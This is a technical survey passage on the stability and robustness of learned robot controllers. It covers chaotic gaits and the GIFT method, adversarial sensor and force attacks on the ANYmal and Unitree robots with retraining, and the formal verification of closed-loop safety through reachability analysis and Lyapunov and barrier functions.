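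The penalty helped more against noise. When Young and Pugeault added random noise, absent from training, to every observation, the penalised actors did significantly better in four of six tasks. But changes in the exponent don't explain this pattern. The standing walker's exponent fell the most, yet it did no better under noise, while the pole swing-up actor improved even though its exponent had risen. Perhaps the penalty mainly keeps the actor away from situations that the model predicts poorly.

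The connection is also likely to be loose because the exponent describes the effect of one tiny disturbance, whereas a noisy sensor disturbs the system at every step. In the one-number system, controllers with k = 0.7 and k = 1.7 both halve a difference at each step, so they have the same exponent. But with continuing measurement errors of up to ε, the first can deviate by up to 1.4ε and the second by up to 3.4ε.

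### Rewards that leave part of the body free

In later work, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute the chaos to the reward. They argue in *GIFT* that stable behaviour emerges only when the reward constrains every dimension of the state. The reward for their simulated humanoid's walking task depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. An actor can earn the full reward whatever the arms do, so training does not push two slightly different arm movements to converge. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since friction can bring a joint to rest even if the reward does not depend on it, but it is a plausible explanation for lightly damped machines.

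A small pendulum experiment supports this. Andrejev (2026), in *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, trained SAC to keep a pendulum upright by moving its pivot up and down. With a reward based on the angle, the pendulum stayed upright but moved chaotically around the vertical. With a reward based on the Lyapunov exponent over a quarter of a second, the actor caught a falling pendulum at 15 degrees and reduced its swing to about 0.01 degrees either way. An earlier study, *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), rewarded trajectories with a low fractal dimension and reported simpler motion without a large loss of reward.

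GIFT, which stands for global stabilisation via intrinsic fine tuning, gives the whole body a target. It starts with an actor trained in the usual way and runs it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each. The run with the highest total reward becomes the reference. At each step of a second round of training, the program finds the point on the reference closest to the current observation and takes the next point as the target. The reward is

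1 / (1 + (κD)²),

where D is the distance between the new observation and the target, and κ is about 2.4. The reward is 1 if the robot hits the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The original task reward plays no part in this round, so the actor simply learns to get onto the reference trajectory and follow it.

Young and Pugeault applied this to SAC and PPO actors, with three random seeds each. The arrows show the change from before to after GIFT, and the highest possible reward is 1,000:

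| Task | SAC reward | SAC exponent | PPO reward | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 976 → 974 | 0.066 → 0.005 | 961 → 904 | 0.046 → 0.053 |
| Walker, run | 759 → 735 | 0.084 → 0.011 | 656 → 635 | 0.107 → 0.064 |
| Humanoid, stand | 937 → 962 | 0.065 → 0.006 | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walk | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 | 28 → 4 | 0.012 → 0.005 |
| Humanoid, run | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 | 12 → 8 | 0.010 → 0.006 |

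With SAC, the improvement was large and cost little or no reward. For the walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034. The paper doesn't give the unit, but the 2024 study counted time in steps and found exponents of a similar size, so "per step" is the likely reading. An error of 0.0001 then reaches size 1 after

ln(10,000) / 0.1918 ≈ 48 steps

before GIFT, and after

ln(10,000) / 0.0034 ≈ 2,700 steps

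afterwards. Since a run lasts 1,000 steps, the error would grow only about thirtyfold, to 0.003, by the end. Five of the six SAC exponents, including the one for the standing walker, also fell below the threshold of about 0.01 at which the return can become fractal.

None of the exponents became negative, but that is probably an unrealistic goal for a walking robot. If a walker starts a millimetre further along a flat track and its actor doesn't receive its position on the track, it takes the same steps and stays a millimetre ahead. This difference never shrinks, so the maximal exponent can't be below zero however well the robot walks.

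The results with PPO were much worse. The exponent fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and rose slightly on the sixth, where the walker also lost 6 per cent of its reward. Young and Pugeault write that GIFT reduced the exponent by about an order of magnitude for both algorithms, but their own figures for PPO don't support this.

On the humanoid tasks, PPO had never learned to stand or walk, and GIFT made its tiny rewards even smaller. This is probably because even the best of 128 runs was bad, so GIFT trained the actor to reproduce a failure more consistently. These failed actors had exponents as low as those of the successful SAC actors, so a low exponent does not show whether a robot can walk. Andrejev had to guard against a similar problem by penalising the actor for leaving a narrow range, because otherwise it could have obtained a good exponent by accelerating the pivot downwards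 forever.

Young and Pugeault acknowledge other limits. The actor may not converge if it starts far from the reference, and the reference may pass through states that are hard to control. GIFT works only with what the actor can observe, so it may miss divergence in quantities that no sensor measures.

### Is a chaotic gait dangerous?

Young and Pugeault argue that chaos rules out guarantees of safe and reliable behaviour, because nobody can predict a chaotic system's long-term behaviour from an imperfect measurement. They are right about prediction, but a safety guarantee doesn't always need one. In the system s′ = 4s(1 − s), a state known to within 0.0001 becomes unpredictable after about 13 steps. Yet s(1 − s) is never more than 1/4, so a state that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. If every state in that range is safe, the controller is provably safe forever. If states above 0.9 count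 as a crash, almost every trajectory soon crashes. And if the coefficient is 4.1 instead of 4, s can exceed 1, after which it becomes negative and decreases without bound.

The danger depends on which states the chaotic motion can reach. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a small difference grows, not how large it eventually becomes, so it can't be used to identify those states. For example, two trajectories of a standing robot may separate quickly and still differ only by a slight sway.

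In the 2024 results with Dreamer V3, the standing walker had the highest exponent of any task, 0.169, and nearly the highest reward, 973 out of a possible 1,000. On the three simple tasks, Dreamer V3's states diverged while its rewards converged, so the different trajectories were equally good by that measure. Walking can be chaotic even without a controller. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022) describes models of unpowered two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope. As the conditions change, a regular gait gives way to one that repeats every two steps, then every four, and finally to a chaotic gait in which the machine still walks.

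A high average reward can also hide falls. If 973 is a plain average, at most about 5 per cent of runs scored below 500. But GIFT's scores are interquartile means, so a robot could fall in a fifth of its runs without affecting the score. The paper reports that SAC's humanoid often fell because of its unstable dynamics, which is the best evidence in these studies that chaos can cause real failures. After GIFT, a humanoid stayed upright from the same starting position as one that had fallen.

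Even if a robot never falls, its reward may omit something that matters. A humanoid whose arms move unpredictably can earn the full reward for walking and still hit a person standing beside it. Chaos also makes accidents harder to investigate. If errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.192 per step, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place reaches size 1 in 192 steps, so an engineer who repeats a simulated fall on a different computer may see the robot keep walking.

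Convergence can also be dangerous if trajectories converge on the wrong place. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, looked for such places by running trained navigation policies from many starting points and recording where the agent ended up. Some policies that looked successful by their reward had "trap" states, where the agent got stuck away from its goal. Near obstacles, they treat rapid divergence over a limited number of steps as a good sign, because it can mean that the policy steers paths away from the obstacle. This fits the earlier example of a vehicle that must pass a post on one side or the other. But the exponent only measures separation, so one still has to check that neither path hits the post.

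Nasir and Zenati also derive a guarantee that holds for a limited time. If the exponent over T steps is at most σ throughout a convex region, two trajectories that start there a distance δ apart are at most e^(σT)δ apart after T steps. With σ = 0.1 and T = 10, a difference can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7. However, they estimate σ from neighbouring points on a grid, so the guarantee could fail if differences grow faster in a narrow region between those points.

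Researchers who study human walking have compared the exponent with balance problems. *The condition for dynamic stability in humans walking with feedback control* explains that in their field, walking counts as stable if it is unlikely to include a fall, which is a different property from convergence. *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures* reports that the exponent distinguishes people who fall from people who don't with at most 80 per cent accuracy. In *Detecting artificially impaired balance in human locomotion*, Wu, Raitor and colleagues (2025) impaired the balance of ten healthy people with ankle braces, eye masks or jets of air. Simple measures such as the variability of step width detected the impairment at least 86 per cent of the time, while the exponent detected it no more than 68 per cent of the time. These exponents are rough estimates from the recorded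 motion of one point on the body over a single stride. A simulator gives access to the full state, so it may allow a more informative measurement.

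## Small sensor errors and a real walking robot

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulators, and many could falsify every input at once. A real walking robot has accurate joint sensors, a less reliable estimate of its own tilt, and an operator who tells it where to go. Shi and colleagues limited their attacks on ANYmal to disturbances it could plausibly meet, then tried one attack on the physical robot.

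### Two walking policies and a smooth adversary

They used the blind controller with 48 inputs as a simple test case. It has two hidden layers and no memory, and it was trained without random pushes. The harder target was the terrain-perceiving controller that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained it with large errors in the terrain map so that the robot could keep walking by feel when its cameras or laser scanner failed.

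As in the 2021 simulations, the adversary is a trained network. It receives the same observations as the walking policy and is penalized for every step on which the robot has not failed. It also receives small rewards for tilting the robot's body, shaking it and overloading the joints, which guide its training before it has caused any falls. An adversary that received the negative of the robot's reward, as the 2021 one did, could not make the robot fall. Under this walking reward, a robot that keeps walking badly is penalized, while a fall ends the run with a reward of zero, so the adversary did better by making the robot walk badly than by making it fall.

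Shi and colleagues based the limits on experience with robots in the field and left the accurate joint sensors alone. For the terrain-perceiving controller, the limits were:

| Disturbance | Largest value | Largest change in 0.02 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Error in estimated orientation | 3° | 0.3° |
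| Force on each foot | 15 N | 1.5 N |

The limit on the rate of change matters because an unrestricted adversary tends to flip between its largest positive and negative values, whereas the robot's real orientation errors change more gradually. To make the adversary more realistic, Shi and colleagues also penalised the product of the layer norms of its network, a technique for smoothing actors. The smoother attacks still caused falls.

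### Random pushes and human testers

In simulation, the blind robot walked across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Shi and colleagues also ran four standard tests within the same force limits: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

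The adversary could change its push 50 times a second, which gave it an advantage besides skill. To compare it with people, Shi and colleagues limited it to five actions a second and withheld the joint measurements, which the human testers couldn't read off the screen. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock over the same simulated robot. The volunteers could push it with a joystick and override its sideways and turning commands, and each had five minutes after learning the controls. Only three succeeded, averaging between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. The adversary brought the robot down in 1.38 seconds on average, enough time for only about seven changes of push.

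This policy had never trained against random pushes, so its failures should have been easy to find. Yet a developer who relied on the four standard tests, or on most of the volunteers, would have concluded that it was robust. The volunteers had only five minutes, and professional testers might do better with a week.

Random tests can still expose large weaknesses. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot's success rate fell to 12 per cent under strong random changes to its velocity command.

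### Three degrees

Experimenters can't reproduce precisely timed forces on a real robot's feet, so the hardware attack on the terrain-perceiving controller used only orientation errors and changing commands. In simulation, errors of up to 3° combined with these commands made the robot fall on flat ground. The same attack destabilised the real ANYmal. To avoid damaging it, the experimenters stopped it just before it fell. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality.

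This agreement matters because a failure found in a simulator may be a quirk of the simulator. Here the simulation correctly predicted that the real robot would lose its balance at 3° and keep it at 2°. This does not prove that 2° is a safe limit, because the weaker attack was a scaled-down version of one designed for 3°. An adversary trained for 2° might find a different sequence that makes the robot lose its balance.

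An orientation error of 3° is realistic. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and the largest errors were almost 3°. Errors tend to be larger on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot.

But a 3° orientation error alone did not make ANYmal fall. Within the limits in the table, false orientations, changing commands and forces on the feet caused falls only in combination, and any two of them were enough. A changing command isn't a sensor error, since the operator or navigation software has actually requested a different speed. An engineer who tested each type of disturbance separately, even with a learned adversary, would have found no failure.

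The result also doesn't show that small changes in the actor network's input cause especially large changes in its output. The attack lasts many steps, so moderate changes of action could build up as the robot moves until it can't recover. Further simulations showed a weakness that depends as much on where the robot stands as on how sensitive its network is. An adversary with access to the terrain measurements first turned the robot at the edge of a staircase and then used the stairs to make it fall.

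### Retraining against the attack

Shi and colleagues continued training the terrain-perceiving controller in simulation to repair it. The robot had a 5 per cent chance of facing the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance small because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller. These failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot. The operator also applied disturbances during the hardware test. The repair had very little effect on performance, since the average error in following velocity commands changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 metres per second across four types of terrain. In the earlier simulations, some of the robust actors lost a third or more of their ordinary return. ANYmal's adversary was much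 more limited and was used in only a small part of the training, which may explain the difference.

Training with random disturbances gave some protection, but less than training against an adversary. Shi and colleagues trained a separate policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy without this training, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall. Retraining it against the adversary further raised the force needed to make it fall.

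The repaired controller may still have weaknesses. In another simulation, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of the simple policy's training. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted these pushes better, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. The researchers acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. They also didn't attack the terrain measurements, which make up most of the better controller's inputs.

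### The field record

Miki and colleagues report that the controller that fell in these tests never fell in their own deployments, which took place over several seasons in forests, snow, caves and cities. On a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing, the robot stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a detached shoe fixed. It finished in 78 minutes, two minutes more than a hiking planner's estimate for people. At 50 decisions a second, the network computed about 234,000 actions on that hike.

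An earlier, blind ANYmal controller from the same laboratory did similarly well. It drove two robots without a failure through four 60-minute missions in an earlier round of the DARPA competition, according to *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020).

The attack may have little practical importance. The robot's orientation estimate was probably wrong by more than 3° at times on wet rocks and tree roots, yet it never fell. The size of an error therefore predicts failure poorly, and the harmful combination of errors and commands must be uncommon in ordinary use. An operator on a hiking trail also has no reason to time changes in the commanded speed to the moments when the robot is least able to handle them.

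On the other reading, the field record covers only the situations that occurred. Each element of the attack is ordinary, and a large fleet of robots would encounter far more combinations of them than a few prototypes would. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible". Their experiments show that the risk exists, but the researchers don't estimate how often a robot would fall.

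The weakness also appears to have practical consequences. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one reacted more robustly. Training against an artificial attack had therefore also helped with physical conditions that a robot can encounter. These were demonstrations, though, and give little evidence of how much safer the retrained robot would be over a year of work.

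### The same pattern in a humanoid

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a larger hardware comparison in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid with either domain randomization or a learned adversary. The adversary could disturb the observations, the actions and the joint motors, but it was penalized for each step on which it attacked, so its attacks were limited to vulnerable moments, such as when the robot moved from flat ground onto stairs.

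In simulation, policies trained with domain randomization succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time under random disturbances and never under the adversary's attacks. Policies trained against the adversary succeeded 97.4 and 95.7 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers then tested both kinds of walking policy on the real robot, 20 times on each terrain, without any artificial attack:

| Terrain | Success with domain randomization | Success with adversarial training |
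|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Failures fell from 36 to 10 in 100 attempts. Compared with the whiteboard demonstration, this is stronger evidence that the weaknesses an adversary finds overlap with those that cause ordinary falls. The policy trained with domain randomization often tripped on thin ridges where one terrain met another, because the robot's terrain map missed them. The simulated adversary had also concentrated on a change of terrain. However, the adversary disturbed so many parts of the system that the improvement can't be credited to better handling of wrong observations alone.

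### When a camera fails

Terrain sensors can fail completely, so they need a different kind of test. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, to score the reliability of its depth camera. If the score falls below 0.5, the program replaces the camera's contribution with zeros and the robot walks by feel. The program uses the camera again only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

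The researchers covered the real camera, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it and corrupted its images, with five trials for each combination of speed and terrain. The robot walked normally in nearly all conditions. The failures came from strong artificial motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. Ignoring the camera is sensible when the error is large, but it wouldn't help with a 3° orientation error, which looks like a normal reading. A robot also can't cross a gap by feel if it has to see the gap to jump it.

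Other recent hardware tests are impressive but small. The humanoid in *SOLO* (2026) walked 1.5 kilometres outdoors without help, and its developers ran ten trials on each of seven terrains. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports ten trials for each combination of terrain and gait, and a four-minute endurance run. Even a robot that falls on one attempt in ten has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten in a row. The humanoid in *ReLoco* (2026) walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes under random commands without falling. But when people kicked it while it stood still, 34 of 47 kicks knocked it over and eight more triggered a protective shutdown. It got up by itself after all 34 falls, which limits the consequences of a fall but doesn't protect people nearby.

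### Are classical controllers safer?

None of this shows that an engineer should prefer a conventional controller. Lee and colleagues compared their learned policy with the model-based controller it replaced on ANYmal. In a forest, the model-based controller often failed on loose branches, thick vegetation and mud, while the learned one never did. Carrying a 10-kilogram load, which its training hadn't included, the learned policy still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, and the model-based controller couldn't climb any. On a wet whiteboard, the model-based controller swung its legs wildly and fell, while the learned one kept walking.

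Later comparisons mostly show the same pattern, but less strongly. On the real two-legged robot in *MOBIUS* (2025), the learned policy followed forward speed commands slightly less accurately than a model-based controller but drifted less in other directions. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a learned policy for a four-legged robot followed commands about as well as the manufacturer's model-based controller. The manufacturer's controller made the feet slip during fast speed changes, so the researchers had to use gentler commands with that controller.

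Such comparisons can be unfair to the classical controller. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, note that researchers usually optimise the learned controller for the exact task but tune the classical one by hand, often for an easier task. When they gave both controllers of a simulated quadrotor the same objective, practice data and information about the path ahead, most of the learned controller's advantage disappeared. The learned controller reacted faster, but the classical one, a formula with eight adjustable constants, eventually followed the path more precisely.

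They then tested both in a simulator with realistic motors, which respond with a delay and can't exceed a maximum thrust:

| Controller | Simulator used for training or tuning | Average reward (maximum 15) | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | simple motors | 2.9 | 0.86 m |
| Learned | realistic motors | 13.1 | 0.16 m |
| Classical | simple motors | 12.7 | 0.23 m |
| Classical | realistic motors | 12.6 | 0.18 m |

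The learned controller failed when its training had left out the motor delay, probably because it had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands. The delay hardly affected the classical controller. Training with realistic motors fixed the learned controller, but the designer had to know that the delay mattered. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found on a real drone that a classical layer beneath the network can compensate for part of such a mismatch between simulation and hardware. The drone's largest remaining difference from simulation was sideways drift, which the paper attributes mainly to an unreliable optical-flow sensor.

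Learned attacks can also defeat classical controllers. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary against an open-source model predictive controller for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with the same limits on orientation errors and commands as for ANYmal. The adversary made the simulated robot fall, although this controller has no actor network. The experiment doesn't show which kind of controller is more robust, because the robots differed and there was no hardware test. A fair test would train a separate adversary against each controller on the same physical robot. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of shared benchmarks as a major bottleneck, because most studies that move policies from simulation to reality use customised hardware.

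## Proving that the controlled system stays safe

A search that finds no harmful error leaves open whether a worse one exists. A proof can settle the matter, but only for the statement it actually proves. Researchers prove at least three kinds of statement about actor networks, illustrated here with the throttle network:

| Statement | Example | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes little | At half throttle, errors of 0.01 m/s in both speeds change the throttle by at most 0.2 | the network |
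| The actor chooses no forbidden action in a region | The throttle is closed whenever the measured speed is at or above the requested speed | the network |
| No trajectory reaches an unsafe state | The car never exceeds the requested speed by more than 0.5 m/s | the network and a model of the car |

The statements about single actions are true for every car, but the statement about trajectories is false for the car described earlier whose engine responds a second late, because that car can overshoot by about 3 metres per second.

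An actor whose output never changes can still be unsafe, as in the unstable one-number system, where deviations grow unless the actor corrects them. Banning certain actions can also fail to prevent harm. For example, a rule might forbid accelerating within 10 metres of an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it can obey the rule at every step and still crash.

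*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls a proof *step-wise* if it concerns single decisions and *multi-step* if it concerns trajectories. Only three entries in its overview of tools are multi-step.

### Safe steps and unsafe runs

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two can differ. They trained a TD3 actor to steer a wheeled robot around eight obstacles, using only 26 units per hidden layer to keep verification practical. For each state along a run, a verifier computed the range of actions that input errors of up to 0.01 could cause. A program then simulated nine actions from this range, following the robot's movement until the next decision. The state passed if none of the nine led to a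 collision.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| States that passed | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed in runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold while the share of states that passed hardly changed. The check covers only the next decision, so a robot can pass it at 47 of 50 states (94 per cent) and still crash because of the other three. He and colleagues say that the check is not a proof of closed-loop safety. It also tests only nine actions from each range, although the range is a proven bound.

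A proof about trajectories must define danger in terms of the true state. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, point out that a crash can't sensibly be defined as a property of raw camera images, and that observations may be wrong. Their method starts from one known state and computes every action that an observation error within a given bound could cause. It simulates each action, then repeats the calculation from each resulting state for a chosen number of steps. If no sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps under every error within the bound.

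This method needs a simulator but no equations. However, it works only if the actor chooses from a short list of actions, and even with two possible actions at each of 20 steps, the tree has about a million branches. A torque can take infinitely many values, so a proof for a walking robot has to handle whole sets of states at once.

### Reachability analysis

A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given time. Reachability analysis computes these sets step by step, starting from a set of possible initial states. Each step calculates a range for the actor's output over the current set, then uses a model of the machine to compute a set containing every possible next state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes this procedure for machines that keep moving between decisions. The action stays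 constant until the next decision, and the method also bounds the machine's movement during that time.

If none of the computed sets overlaps the unsafe states, every trajectory is safe for the period covered. An overlap does not prove that the system is safe or unsafe, because each computed set is an over-approximation and the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach.

The unstable one-number system, written as s′ = 1.2s + u with u as the action, shows how the impossible states get in. Suppose the actor computes u = −0.7s and s starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. Then s′ = 0.5s, so the next state is in [−0.5, 0.5]. A program that handles the network and the machine separately finds instead that

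1.2s is in [−1.2, 1.2]
u is in [−0.7, 0.7]
s′ is in [−1.9, 1.9].

The value 1.9 would require s = 1 in the first line and s = −1 in the second. The program has discarded the fact that the action depends on the state, which is the whole point of feedback. The next step starts from the enlarged set and enlarges it again:

| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.9 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±3.61 |
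| 5 | ±0.03 | ±24.8 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±613 |

A controller that halves every deviation therefore appears to let the system explode.

Splitting the initial set reduces the error. If the program divides [−1, 1] into 20 equal pieces, the last piece is [0.9, 1]. There, 1.2s is between 1.08 and 1.2 and u is between −0.7 and −0.63, so s′ is between 0.38 and 0.57. All 20 pieces together give [−0.57, 0.57], which is close to the true range. But splitting each of 12 state variables into 20 pieces would produce 20¹² boxes, or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

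### Keeping the dependence

A better approach is to bound the action by formulas in s instead of by two numbers. The linear relaxation described earlier produces such formulas. Suppose it proves that a network's output is always between −0.7s − 0.05 and −0.7s + 0.05. Substituting these lines into the model gives

0.5s − 0.05 ≤ s′ ≤ 0.5s + 0.05,

so s′ is in [−0.55, 0.55] without any splitting. The two terms in s partly cancel, as they do in the real system.

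With several state variables, the dependence between them matters too. Suppose the true set of states is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step without growing. A program that stores only a range for each variable must draw an upright box around the turned square, and this box is √2 times as wide as the square. At the next step the program turns the box and draws another around it, again √2 times as wide. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the square.

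Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, distinguish two ways of running the calculation. *Concrete* reachability reduces the result to a box after every step, which takes little computation but discards these relationships. *Symbolic* reachability expresses each later state by linear bounds in the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves the relationships from step to step. Their program, CLIPPER, uses concrete reachability by default and switches to symbolic reachability at the steps where the safety check fails. It can also split the set of states in the middle of a trajectory. With the same number of pieces, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

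Other tools use more flexible shapes. CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can tilt and curve to follow the true set of reachable states. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA did better than CLIPPER on vehicles whose heading changes. Every method still overestimates the set somewhat at each step, because the bounds on the network's output are loose and the equations of motion are rarely linear.

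How much excess accumulates also depends on how the actor was trained. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) ran the reachability calculation during training and penalised the volume of the computed sets. A policy trained with a strong penalty and one trained with a weak penalty steered a simulated vehicle along almost identical paths, but the computed sets were much larger for the second policy. An inconclusive result can therefore come from a policy's particular weights, even if its behaviour is safe.

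### Sets the system cannot leave

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, but it sometimes proves safety for all time. In the example, every state in [−1, 1] leads to a state in [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside [−1, 1], so a system that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. Engineers call such a set *invariant*. If the set contains no unsafe state, one step of calculation proves permanent safety, provided that the calculated range is tight enough. Using separate ranges for state and action gave [−1.9, 1.9], which is too wide to prove that the system stays in [−1, 1].

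Chaudhury and colleagues found an invariant set for their vehicle by adding a further training penalty on changes between successive sets late in the run. The computed set at step 23 lay inside the one at step 22, so a vehicle that enters the step 22 set stays near its goal forever.

In their pole-balancing study, Wang and colleagues used an invariant set to account for sensor errors that never stop. A network verifier proves limits on the action, assuming that the measurements stay within certain limits. If the action, sensor errors and model errors stay within their limits, the equations of motion imply that the measurements stay within the limits assumed at the start.

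A one-number version is s′ = 0.5s + u + d, where u is the action and d is a model error of size at most 0.1. Suppose a verifier proves that u is between −0.4 and 0.4 whenever s is in [−1, 1]. Then the next state has a size of at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so a state that starts in [−1, 1] stays there forever, however abruptly the action changes within its range. Bounding the action is enough here because the system settles down without a controller. The system s′ = 1.2s + u doesn't settle by itself, so the proof also has to use the fact that the actor pushes the state toward zero.

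### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Another way to prove something about all trajectories is to find a function that every step decreases. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(s′) < V(s)

for every state s other than the target, where s′ is the next state of the closed loop. If V is continuous and the system's equations are reasonably smooth, states close to the target stay close and eventually settle there. (Despite the name, this is unrelated to computing a Lyapunov exponent.) For s′ = 0.5s, the function V(s) = s² works, because V(s′) = 0.25s². It also provides invariant sets. A trajectory that starts with V ≤ 1 can never reach a state where V is larger than 1.

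A system can often be safe without settling into one state. A robot, for example, can avoid a wall while it keeps moving. A *barrier function* h is negative in every unsafe state, and if h(s) is zero or positive in the current state s, h(s′) is also zero or positive in the next state s′. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never becomes unsafe. The chaotic system s′ = 4s(1 − s) stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there, so h(s) = s(1 − s) is a barrier function if every state in that range is safe. The system has no Lyapunov function on this range because most of its trajectories never settle.

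Both methods require a proof about only one step at a time, so no excess accumulates over a long horizon. But the inequality must hold at every state in the region, and somebody has to find a function that satisfies it. For a simple machine, an engineer may be able to write one down, perhaps based on the machine's energy. For a learned controller, researchers usually train a second neural network to serve as V or h, penalising it at sampled states where the inequality fails.

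Low training error doesn't guarantee anything about states between the training samples, so a verifier must check them. It divides the region into boxes and uses the actor, the model of the machine and the network for V to compute an upper bound on V(s′) − V(s) for each box. If the bound is negative, that box needs no further checking. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again. When it finds a state where V actually increases, the training program can add that state to its data and adjust V or the controller.

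Near the target, V(s′) − V(s) approaches zero, so even a slightly loose bound on it comes out positive. Trained policies also tend to settle near the target instead of exactly on it. For both reasons, it helps to exclude a small ball around the target from verification. Marzari and colleagues comment that learned certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it, since the certificate is another network to check.

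### Certificates for policies that already exist

Reinforcement learning already produces a function that looks like a candidate for V, namely the critic's estimate of all future costs. Discounting spoils it. If J(s) is the discounted total cost from state s, and ℓ is the cost of the current step, then J(s) = ℓ + γJ(s′), so

J(s′) = (J(s) − ℓ)/γ.

The next value of J is smaller than J(s) only if ℓ is more than (1 − γ)J(s). With γ = 0.99, J(s) = 50 and ℓ = 0.3, the next value is 50.2, so J rises even though the controller may be doing well.

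Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, repair this in two ways. They add a learned correction to the critic's estimate, and they allow V to rise for a while as long as it falls on a weighted average over the next M steps:

(1/M) · [σ₁V(s₁) + σ₂V(s₂) + … + σ_M V(s_M)] < V(s).

Here s₁ to s_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are nonnegative and average at least 1. Suppose V goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.4. The ordinary condition fails at the first step because V rises. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the left side is (0.48 + 0.64)/2 = 0.56, which is less than the starting value of 1, so the new condition holds.

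A small linear example shows how much the relaxation helps. For the system x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the best controller depends on the discount factor γ, and it stabilises the system exactly when γ is above 1/3. An ordinary Lyapunov function built from the discounted cost proves stability only for γ above 0.809, so it misses the stable controllers with γ between 1/3 and 0.809. The relaxed two-step condition proves stability for γ above 0.623, and longer horizons bring the limit closer to 1/3.

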